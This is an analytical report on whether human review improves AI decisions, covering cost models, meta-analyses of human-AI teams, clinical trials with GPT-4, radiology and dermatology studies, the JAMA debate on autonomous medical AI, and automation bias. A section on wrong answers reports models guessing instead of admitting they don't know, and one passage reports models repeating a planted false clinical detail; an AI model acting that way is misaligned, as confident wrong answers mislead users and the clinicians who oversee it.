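The machine and the person cost the same when 0.15L = 14.50, which puts L, the cost of an error, at about $97. The machine is cheaper when an error costs less than that, as it might in sorting customer emails. Most medical errors would cost more, so the person would be cheaper there.

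If a person checks the machine's answers for $5 a case but approves everything, the errors remain and the machine's cost rises to $5.50 + 0.20L. The break-even point drops from $97 to about $63. If the checker instead catches half of the errors and changes no right answers to wrong ones, the cost is $5.50 + 0.10L.

| Cost of one error | Machine alone | Machine with useful check | Person alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
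| $20 | $4.50 | $7.50 | $16.00 |
| $100 | $20.50 | $15.50 | $20.00 |
| $500 | $100.50 | $55.50 | $40.00 |

The machine alone is now cheapest if an error costs less than $50, the machine with a check on its work if an error costs between $50 and $190, and the person alone if it costs more. If a check of this quality costs more than about $9.67, however, using either the machine alone or the person alone is always cheaper than checking the machine's work. Checking a legal brief properly can take nearly as long as writing one, so for such work checking may be the cheapest option only for a narrow range of error costs, or for none.

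Falling prices change these results very little. If the machine were free, the error cost at which it breaks even with the person would rise only from $97 to $100. If it were 90% accurate at its current price, that figure would rise to $290. If it were as accurate as the person, it would be cheaper whatever an error cost. For work where mistakes are expensive, a modest gain in accuracy therefore helps more than any further fall in price.

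### Wrong answers and clumsy robots

Selective deferral is easier when a model declines the questions it can't answer. Models differ enormously in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. On the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, these were the rates in autumn 2026:

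| Model | Share of those questions on which it guessed |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The percentages apply only to the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 70 questions in 100 correctly. A model that guesses at the 59% rate gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions, so about one in five of its answers is wrong. A model that guesses at the 4% rate gives about one wrong answer and declines 29 questions, so fewer than one in 50 of its answers is wrong. People need to check everything the first model produces, while their main job with the second is to answer the questions it declines.

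GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two strongest public models overall, but it had the highest guessing rate of the four. It came first when Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks, but it succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts. Systems built for robots may do better. Still, the same model can finish a week of programming, so success at one kind of work is poor evidence of success at another.

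### What the tests leave out

Benchmark tasks, like chess and Go, are easy to score, so METR expects benchmarks in general to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR had already acknowledged: a program scores every task, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes are rarely penalised. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since success on OpenAI's real tasks doubled in seven months while METR's horizons were also growing. Still, the tests are much better evidence of the direction of progress than of what an agent can do in a particular office.

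Real inputs are also messier than test inputs. The patients in Microsoft's study were simulated, while real patients may forget a symptom or describe it badly. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, since code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to use.

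Tests can also miss rare cases. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 patients, a test with 325 cases has only about a 28% chance of including it. The journal's cases are unusual, but doctors have already solved them and written them up, so they can't show what a system does when the record is wrong or the disease is new.

A mistake in a test harms nobody, but in practice it can, and the person or company that chose the machine may not pay for it. Suppose an error in the example above costs $500, of which the company using the machine pays $40 and customers pay the rest. The machine alone then costs the company $8.50 a case, compared with $17 for the person. Once the customers' losses are included, the machine costs $100.50 a case and the person $40.

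## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

To learn whether people still help once a machine is good at a task, researchers have to score the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same work. In most of these experiments, people did better with a machine than without one. But when the machine was better than the person, the pair usually did worse than the machine alone. Nearly all of the experiments used AI that is now several generations old, and very few measured what happened to real patients or customers.

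### The largest collection of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, chosen from 5,126 because they reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several arrangements, which gave 370 results to compare.

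The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and her co-authors converted each result into a common measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A g of 0.5 means the pair scored higher by half the typical spread between scores, and a negative g means it scored lower.

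| Experiments | Pair compared with | g | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better alone | Person alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better alone | Machine alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between options | Better of the two alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | Better of the two alone | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

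If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (g) of 0.64 means that the average person with a machine did better than about 74% of people without one. Machines therefore commonly improved people's performance (augmentation), but the two together did not commonly beat both the person alone and the machine alone (complementarity), except where the person was better than the machine to begin with.

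Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that shows both outcomes. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and identify birds in another. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the machine was equally accurate in each.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
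| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The machine judged 73 hotel reviews in 100 correctly. When people made the final choice, the figure fell to 69, so they must have changed at least four right answers to wrong ones and corrected fewer errors than they introduced. They still scored 14 percentage points higher than they would have alone, so a company that only compared people with and without the machine would have called it a success. In the bird task, by contrast, people must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 errors in every 100 answers.

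Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possibility is that people are better at some tasks because they notice things the machine misses, which would also make them useful reviewers. Training people to judge the machine better would help if the first explanation is right, but under the second it could not supply the missing information.

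The evidence for a difference between decision tasks and creative tasks is weaker. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and her co-authors think creative work divides more naturally between a person and a machine. For example, the person might supply the idea for a picture and the machine might fill in the routine detail. In the decision tasks, the person and the machine usually each produced a complete answer, and the person chose between them.

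In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The losses are therefore evidence against having a person review every answer, but they provide little evidence about selective deferral. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. They showed a small average gain (g = 0.22), but there were too few results to rule out chance. Explaining the machine's answer and showing how confident it was, two popular remedies, also made no significant difference on average.

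The results also varied widely, and almost none of the variation was due to chance. Some pairs may therefore have beaten the machine even where it was better than the person, despite an average loss of 0.54 in those cases. Most experiments also counted every error equally. In the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person might still be worth keeping to prevent rare but very serious errors. They also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if people did better with AI than without it, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison between the pair and the better of the person or machine alone.

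The search ended in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so few of the experiments can have used a modern language model. This matters most for the overall average of −0.23, which depends on how often the machine was the stronger partner. Machines have since overtaken people on many more tasks, so if the split still holds, the same experiments would probably show a larger average loss today.

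The split itself may last longer, because it depends on whether people can tell which answers to change. But people can question a language model and ask for its reasons, which older software rarely allowed. That could help them find errors, or make them easier to persuade. The gain on creative tasks is the result least likely to hold for newer systems, because someone who could improve the writing of a 2022 text generator may have little to add to that of a 2026 one.

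### Studies of clinicians

Medicine has produced more of these comparisons than most fields. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies from clinical settings. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians using it rarely did better than both unaided clinicians and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, which fits the broader pattern, since less experienced doctors have more to learn from the machine. However, this gain is relative to the doctors' unaided performance, not to the AI's performance alone.

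In these studies, clinicians also benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first. Hospitals might still prefer the second arrangement, so that the AI doesn't sway the doctor's first impression.

There is still little pooled evidence on language models in particular, and the individual trials are more informative than the averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only ten met their criteria, and only two of those could be pooled to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The pooled result suggested that clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with a model, but the plausible range ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect. Two studies that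 used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment showed a gain of about five percentage points. Documentation also improved, but between 26% and 36% of it contained factual errors or similar inaccuracies.

### Three trials with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored every part, so the results measure the quality of the reasoning rather than the share of correct diagnoses.

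Physicians with GPT-4 typically scored 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups of physicians was two points, with a plausible range from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this range rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

This trial didn't test whether doctors overrule good advice, though people often cite it as evidence that doctors make AI worse. The physicians had to decide what to ask GPT-4, and 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month or had never used one. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it the whole case and instructions they had refined beforehand. A physician who typed in a narrow question might never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. Goh and his co-authors suggest that this partly explains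 the result, but the trial did not measure it. GPT-4's score alone is also uncertain, because it came from three attempts at each of six cases.

The same group then tested decisions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who happens to find a lump in a patient's lung might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, but suggest repeat scans for someone with a short time to live. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians up to five such cases and scored their answers using a guide prepared by a panel of experts. This time GPT-4 did help. Physicians scored 35.7% without it and 43.0% with it, but took about two minutes longer per case when they used it.

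GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians using it, who spent more than 13 minutes on each case. The comparison may have favoured GPT-4, because the scoring gave points for every reasonable suggestion and took none away for wrong ones, and language models tend to write longer answers than people. Low scores don't imply bad care, because the scoring guides listed far more good suggestions than any doctor would be likely to make.

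A third trial tested whether a better way of working together would help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and scoring from the first trial with 70 physicians. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor:

1. The physician and the system each analyse the case. In one group the system goes first, and in the other the physician does.
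2. The system compares the two analyses, points out where they agree and disagree, and criticises each proposed diagnosis.
3. The physician can discuss the case with the system before giving a final answer.

The trials' scores are set out below. Those in the first column are medians and the rest are averages.

| | Diagnosis with ordinary GPT-4 | Patient management | Diagnosis with the collaborative system |
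| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 35.7% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 43.0% | 85% (AI first), 82% (physician first) |
| AI alone | 92% | 43.7% | 87% |

The physicians in the third trial did 7 to 10 points better with the system than without it. The system alone had the highest average, but its small lead could be due to chance. The paper's summary gives the system's score as 90%, which is close to its median. The trial was too small to show whether the physicians slightly improved the system's answers, slightly worsened them or made no difference.

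Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the first trial to the new way of working, because physicians without AI scored about the same in both. More experience with AI may also have contributed, since about 39% of the physicians in the new trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. The scores without AI also came from the group in which physicians assessed the case before consulting the system, so some of that group's gain may have come from a second look at the case.

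In that group, the system was effectively reviewing the physicians' work. After they consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

However, the physician's answer apparently influenced the system's, which makes their agreement less reassuring. In a sample of cases, the system's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the system went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would have to collect both before sharing either.

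Physicians with GPT-4 did not score higher than GPT-4 alone in any of the three trials. They scored far lower in the first trial, where they used an ordinary chatbot, and came close in the other two. This is good evidence that physicians added little to GPT-4's performance on written cases. Only the first trial suggests that adding a physician made performance much worse, and the physicians in that trial may not have seen GPT-4's best answers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and would probably score higher alone. It is harder to predict how physicians would do with them, because a better model's answers might also be more convincing to doctors.

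### Radiologists at work

Radiologists provide a more direct test of review, since software can show them its prediction without their asking. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) showed professional radiologists the AI's prediction, information about the patient that the AI lacked, both, or neither.

Information about the patient made the radiologists more accurate on average, but the AI's predictions did not. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes that the radiologists saw a precise figure, such as the probability of pneumonia, so vague advice doesn't explain the failure. They gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, an error called correlation neglect.

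The radiologists therefore had useful information that the machine lacked, and they could have beaten it if they had combined their information well with the machine's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same findings.

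In the Xinjiang study of lung scans, by contrast, the software was less accurate than the radiologists but still helped them, which fits the split that Vaccaro and her co-authors found.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists used software that detects blood clots in the lung in daily practice, as it was introduced between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of cases where it found no clot, but in only 84% where it found one. During the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots it reported. They rejected fewer later on, either because they had learned when the software was right or because they had stopped questioning it (automation bias). Agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The workload per radiologist doubled over the period without a change in diagnostic speed. The paper leaves the effects on patients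 for later work.

Trials of breast screening have given better evidence from daily practice. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, a 2026 paper on how AI may change the profession, describes two trials that replaced some of this work with AI. In the MASAI trial, a single reading with AI support was as accurate as two human readings and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a British trial, AI replaced the second reader. Performance was equal, and human reading fell by 46%.

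In both trials, the hospitals kept the same accuracy with almost half the work, so the pair did not have to beat the machine or the radiologists to show a benefit. Neither trial tested AI reading alone, and a radiologist was still responsible for the result.

### Where specialists still did better

A study from June 2026 shows that experienced specialists can still beat AI built for their field. Researchers in Lyon tested three AI systems and 652 physicians on 1,117 skin lesions, deliberately including rare and unusual ones. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives these results for sorting the lesions into nine categories:

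| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Dermatologists with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, using images of the lesion only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with further photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians, on average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under a year's experience | 59.1% |
| An older neural network | 56.7% |

The specialists beat the best version of PanDerm by only two points, and the average physician scored well below it. Extra information made PanDerm less accurate. The researchers think this was partly because the photographs differed from those it had trained on. Real records often differ from training data in the same way, so giving a machine more context doesn't automatically remove the advantage people get from context.

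On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for physicians overall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of malignant lesions correctly identified and the percentage of benign lesions correctly identified. PanDerm correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, so it must have identified only about 70% of the malignant ones. The physicians identified a larger share of the malignant lesions, so they must have correctly identified fewer than 60% of the benign ones.

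Whether PanDerm or the physicians do better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 lesions in 1,000 are malignant, and the physicians catch 80% of these and clear 50% of the rest, which would give the same 0.65. PanDerm would miss 30 cancers and raise 54 false alarms, while the physicians would miss 20 and raise 450. That is about 40 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found, which many patients might accept. The most experienced dermatologists caught the largest share of malignant lesions of any group.

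The Lyon study didn't test dermatologists working with AI, although its authors recommend the combination. *Editor's Pick*, from UCSF CODEX, a University of California group that works on diagnosis, describes an experiment in which a clinician and a language model together were more accurate than either alone. Teams of medical students and one or more models also beat groups of clinicians. Such gains are most likely when people and models miss different diagnoses, because a combined list then fills gaps in both.

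### The dispute over human review

The health policy expert Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew a much stronger conclusion from this research in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI is consistently better at such a task, a physician who checks its work will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" areas of care by 2030.

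For the claim that AI is better, they cite results such as these, reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026):

- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians who judged the recordings rated Google's system AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 physicians managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
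- In a 2023 trial, patients with diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

They also cite an early version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO study. They base their claim that review does harm on the collection by Vaccaro and her co-authors, the clinical studies that Liu and colleagues analysed, and the first GPT-4 trial. They attribute the harm to doctors' reluctance to accept advice from software (algorithm aversion) and to doctors losing skills they no longer practise (deskilling).

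Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. That is true under the review rule unless doctors are very selective about which answers they change. The AI would make ten errors in 10,000 answers, so a doctor who caught five of them would have to spoil fewer than five of the 9,990 right answers to reduce the total number of errors.

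None of the medical systems in the essay's main comparisons was close to 99.9% accurate. If o3 is right in 60% of hard cases, a reviewer who corrects only one in five of its errors would still raise accuracy, provided they wrongly change fewer than about 13% of its right answers. Doctors who solve 15.9% of the cases alone may not manage even that. Still, the essay's evidence that these systems are better than doctors is much stronger than its evidence that they are too accurate for doctors to improve.

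The evidence on review is also more mixed than the essay's conclusion implies. In the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors collected, combining people and machines lowered performance on average where the machine was better, but most of the experiments were not about medicine. In two of the three GPT-4 trials, physicians with AI scored about as well as AI alone, which suggests that review wastes time more than it worsens care. The essay also makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

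Emanuel and his co-authors set aside an analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable for judging how good AI is now, but the GPT-4 trial they rely on is also old. Its result for GPT-4 alone can serve as a minimum for what newer models can do, but physicians using a newer model could do better or worse than those who used GPT-4.

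#### Who stands to gain

Two of the essay's authors have large financial interests in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In an earlier article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla disclosed that doctors supervise Curai's AI, so less supervision could lower the company's costs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It also complains that JAMA's press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study", although it is an opinion piece.

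The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, including doctors who consult for drug companies. He thinks it entirely possible that doctors will override AI and harm patients. The essay's strongest opponent, the American Medical Association (AMA), represents physicians, so it also has an interest. These interests don't change the results of the trials, which other people ran, but they matter more for which studies the essay included and how much weight it gave them.

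#### Simulated cases

Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies didn't take place in real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Goh and his co-authors had similarly warned that their own trial didn't test whether GPT-4 could collect the facts of a case from a patient, because clinicians had already chosen and summarised them. They also said that the result was not an argument for diagnosis without a physician.

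An unsigned response below Prasad's post takes this objection further, arguing that a human expert has already made sure a test case is complete and true before a model sees it. A doctor who reviews the model's answer then has few false facts to correct, whereas checking the facts is an important part of reviewing a real patient's record. The response cites a study of 2,400 real patients in which models did far worse when they had to gather the information themselves. In another experiment it cites, researchers planted one false detail in the clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers.

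This is the best objection to using the GPT-4 trials as evidence about human review. It applies less to MAI-DxO, which had to gather information itself, though only from simulated patients. The objection also doesn't show that doctors would catch the false details. Researchers could test this by giving the same unedited hospital records, with known errors in them, to doctors alone, AI alone and doctors using AI.

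#### Patient outcomes

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that a better score on a task doesn't always mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where clinicians with AI support wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans but the rate of treatment failure didn't change. Other measures of hospital quality also often improve without patients getting healthier.

The Kenyan trial tested AI as an assistant, so it is no more evidence for keeping clinicians than for removing them. It does show that an improvement on paper can fail to benefit patients. Few studies check for this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most measured short-term performance on a task, not effects on patients or hospitals. The insulin trial is some of the essay's better evidence because it involved real patients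 and measured a result that matters to them. But adjusting a dose based on regular blood-sugar readings is an unusually well-defined task, with rapid feedback on every decision.

#### The work that the cases leave out

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, accepted that Emanuel might be right about the tasks but replied that "medicine is not a collection of tasks", according to The Medical Republic. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes the AMA's framework, which lists human connection and clinical judgment among physicians' lasting responsibilities. A written case doesn't test whether a frightened patient will admit to not taking a medicine or agree to an operation.

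The essay's claim covers only cognitive tasks, so this reply doesn't refute it. The authors accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. Prasad adds that comforting patients takes a small part of an oncologist's week, and that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could often do it. People may therefore remain essential to care even if they don't have to approve each diagnosis and not all of them are physicians.

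In *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) also argue that human review can't be relied on to protect patients, and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless when an AI tool flags it as suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means extra paperwork, and blame if the tool turns out to be right. The paperwork and the risk of blame give the doctor reasons to agree with the tool that have nothing to do with whether it is correct. The trials with written cases leave out these pressures.

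Emanuel and his critics agree that trials in real clinics are needed. He told Southwick that these are hard to run because regulators, insurers and courts have no settled way to deal with care by AI alone. No one has a reliable figure for how often doctors misdiagnose patients either, so it is hard to say how good an AI would have to be to replace doctors.

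## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

People reviewing a machine's work can correct only the errors they notice, and errors are harder to notice when the machine is nearly always right. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controls did the routine work while an operator watched.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies that nobody planned for. But operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose the practice they need for those emergencies. Physical skills fade without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. Operators usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the work takes more skill than usual and their own skills have weakened.

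They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to react to a sudden alarm doesn't have time for that. The operators of the early 1980s could at least draw on years of manual work, which later generations would not have.

Watching for rare faults is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments published by Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Doctors who must give an answer for every scan are more active than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to them. But they still get little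 practice at finding errors. If a machine is 99.9% accurate and a reviewer checks 12 answers an hour, an error comes up about once every 83 hours, or roughly every two working weeks.

### A failing aid for heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 physicians would notice an AI aid failing in stages. The physicians classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the last. In the last block, the sound and the on-screen image also came from different recordings, a further clue that something was wrong.

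The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so always choosing the opposite answer would have scored 100%, while tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed them.

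Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, but they became less confident in them. From the second block on, their final answers were worse because, after seeing the AI's answers, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

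The experiment gave no sign that physicians are better protected from a failing AI if they give their own answer first. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. With only 24 people in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

The physicians were at a disadvantage compared with hospital doctors because they had no patient to examine and 18 of them were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. But they weren't tired or in a hurry, and a drop from 90% to zero within 40 cases is much more obvious than most real faults would be.

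### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors often find out later whether a treatment worked, which gives them another chance to discover that a machine is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors use that chance. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

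The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
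| --- | --- | --- |
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

By following the labels, the physicians limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The treated patients were also weak evidence against the labels, because with about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance. A physician who started with good reason to trust the labels could sensibly have kept some of that trust.

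The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and both groups recovered at about the same rate. That was enough to rule out a large benefit, yet the physicians gave the drug an average rating of about 57. The AI may not have caused the whole mistake, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no group that worked without labels. The labels did cause the difference in ratings between the two kinds of patient, but a senior colleague's labels might have had the same effect. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. They think physicians would have paid more attention to the outcomes if they had known the AI was experimental.

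### Drivers who see the obstacle and still hit it

A driver who supervises a car has only seconds to notice a failure. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes Volvo test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In the main test, 76 people drove for 30 minutes in a car that steered and braked very reliably but needed supervision. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, and the automation did not avoid it.

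Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. According to *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, neither reminders to pay attention nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. All the drivers who crashed had high trust in the system. They had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it, so a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road would not have identified them as a risk.

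Some automated cars let the driver do something else until the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond, measured from the request to their first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

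A warning time based on the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers. Some take far longer, particularly if absorbed in another task. Liang and colleagues found that longer warnings make takeovers safer up to a point. Beyond that they add little, and drivers may ignore a very early request because it looks like a false alarm. The team recommends predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin.

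Drivers of real cars may get far less time than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their abilities and drifted out of their lanes only 0.47 and 0.56 seconds after warning the driver. A driver who waited for the warning and reacted in the average time would have started to steer or brake about two seconds after the car left its lane.

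### Trusting too much and too little

The physicians and drivers in these experiments showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare quality, warns that the bias is stronger under time pressure and heavy workloads. Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but doctors who check every answer carefully may not save any time.

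Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's answer even when the machine is known to be more accurate. The same people can show both tendencies. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right 90% of the time and physicians using it were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its right answers. In the last block, the same physicians accepted 42% of its wrong answers.

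One explanation is that people judge advice by whether it fits what they already think. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes clinicians who reject correct AI answers that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that support it. These clinicians trust AI too little in some cases and too much in others, without any fixed attitude to it. That would fit the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, in which physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how often they gave the drug.

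People also make both mistakes when they can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree on 100 cases, and the machine is right in 70 of them.

| How often the doctor gives way | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 80% | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If the doctor defers to the machine at random, trusting it more means rejecting fewer of its correct answers but accepting more of its wrong ones. The best policy is then to always defer. To do better, the doctor has to know which answers to doubt, and can't learn that from a general instruction to trust AI more or less.

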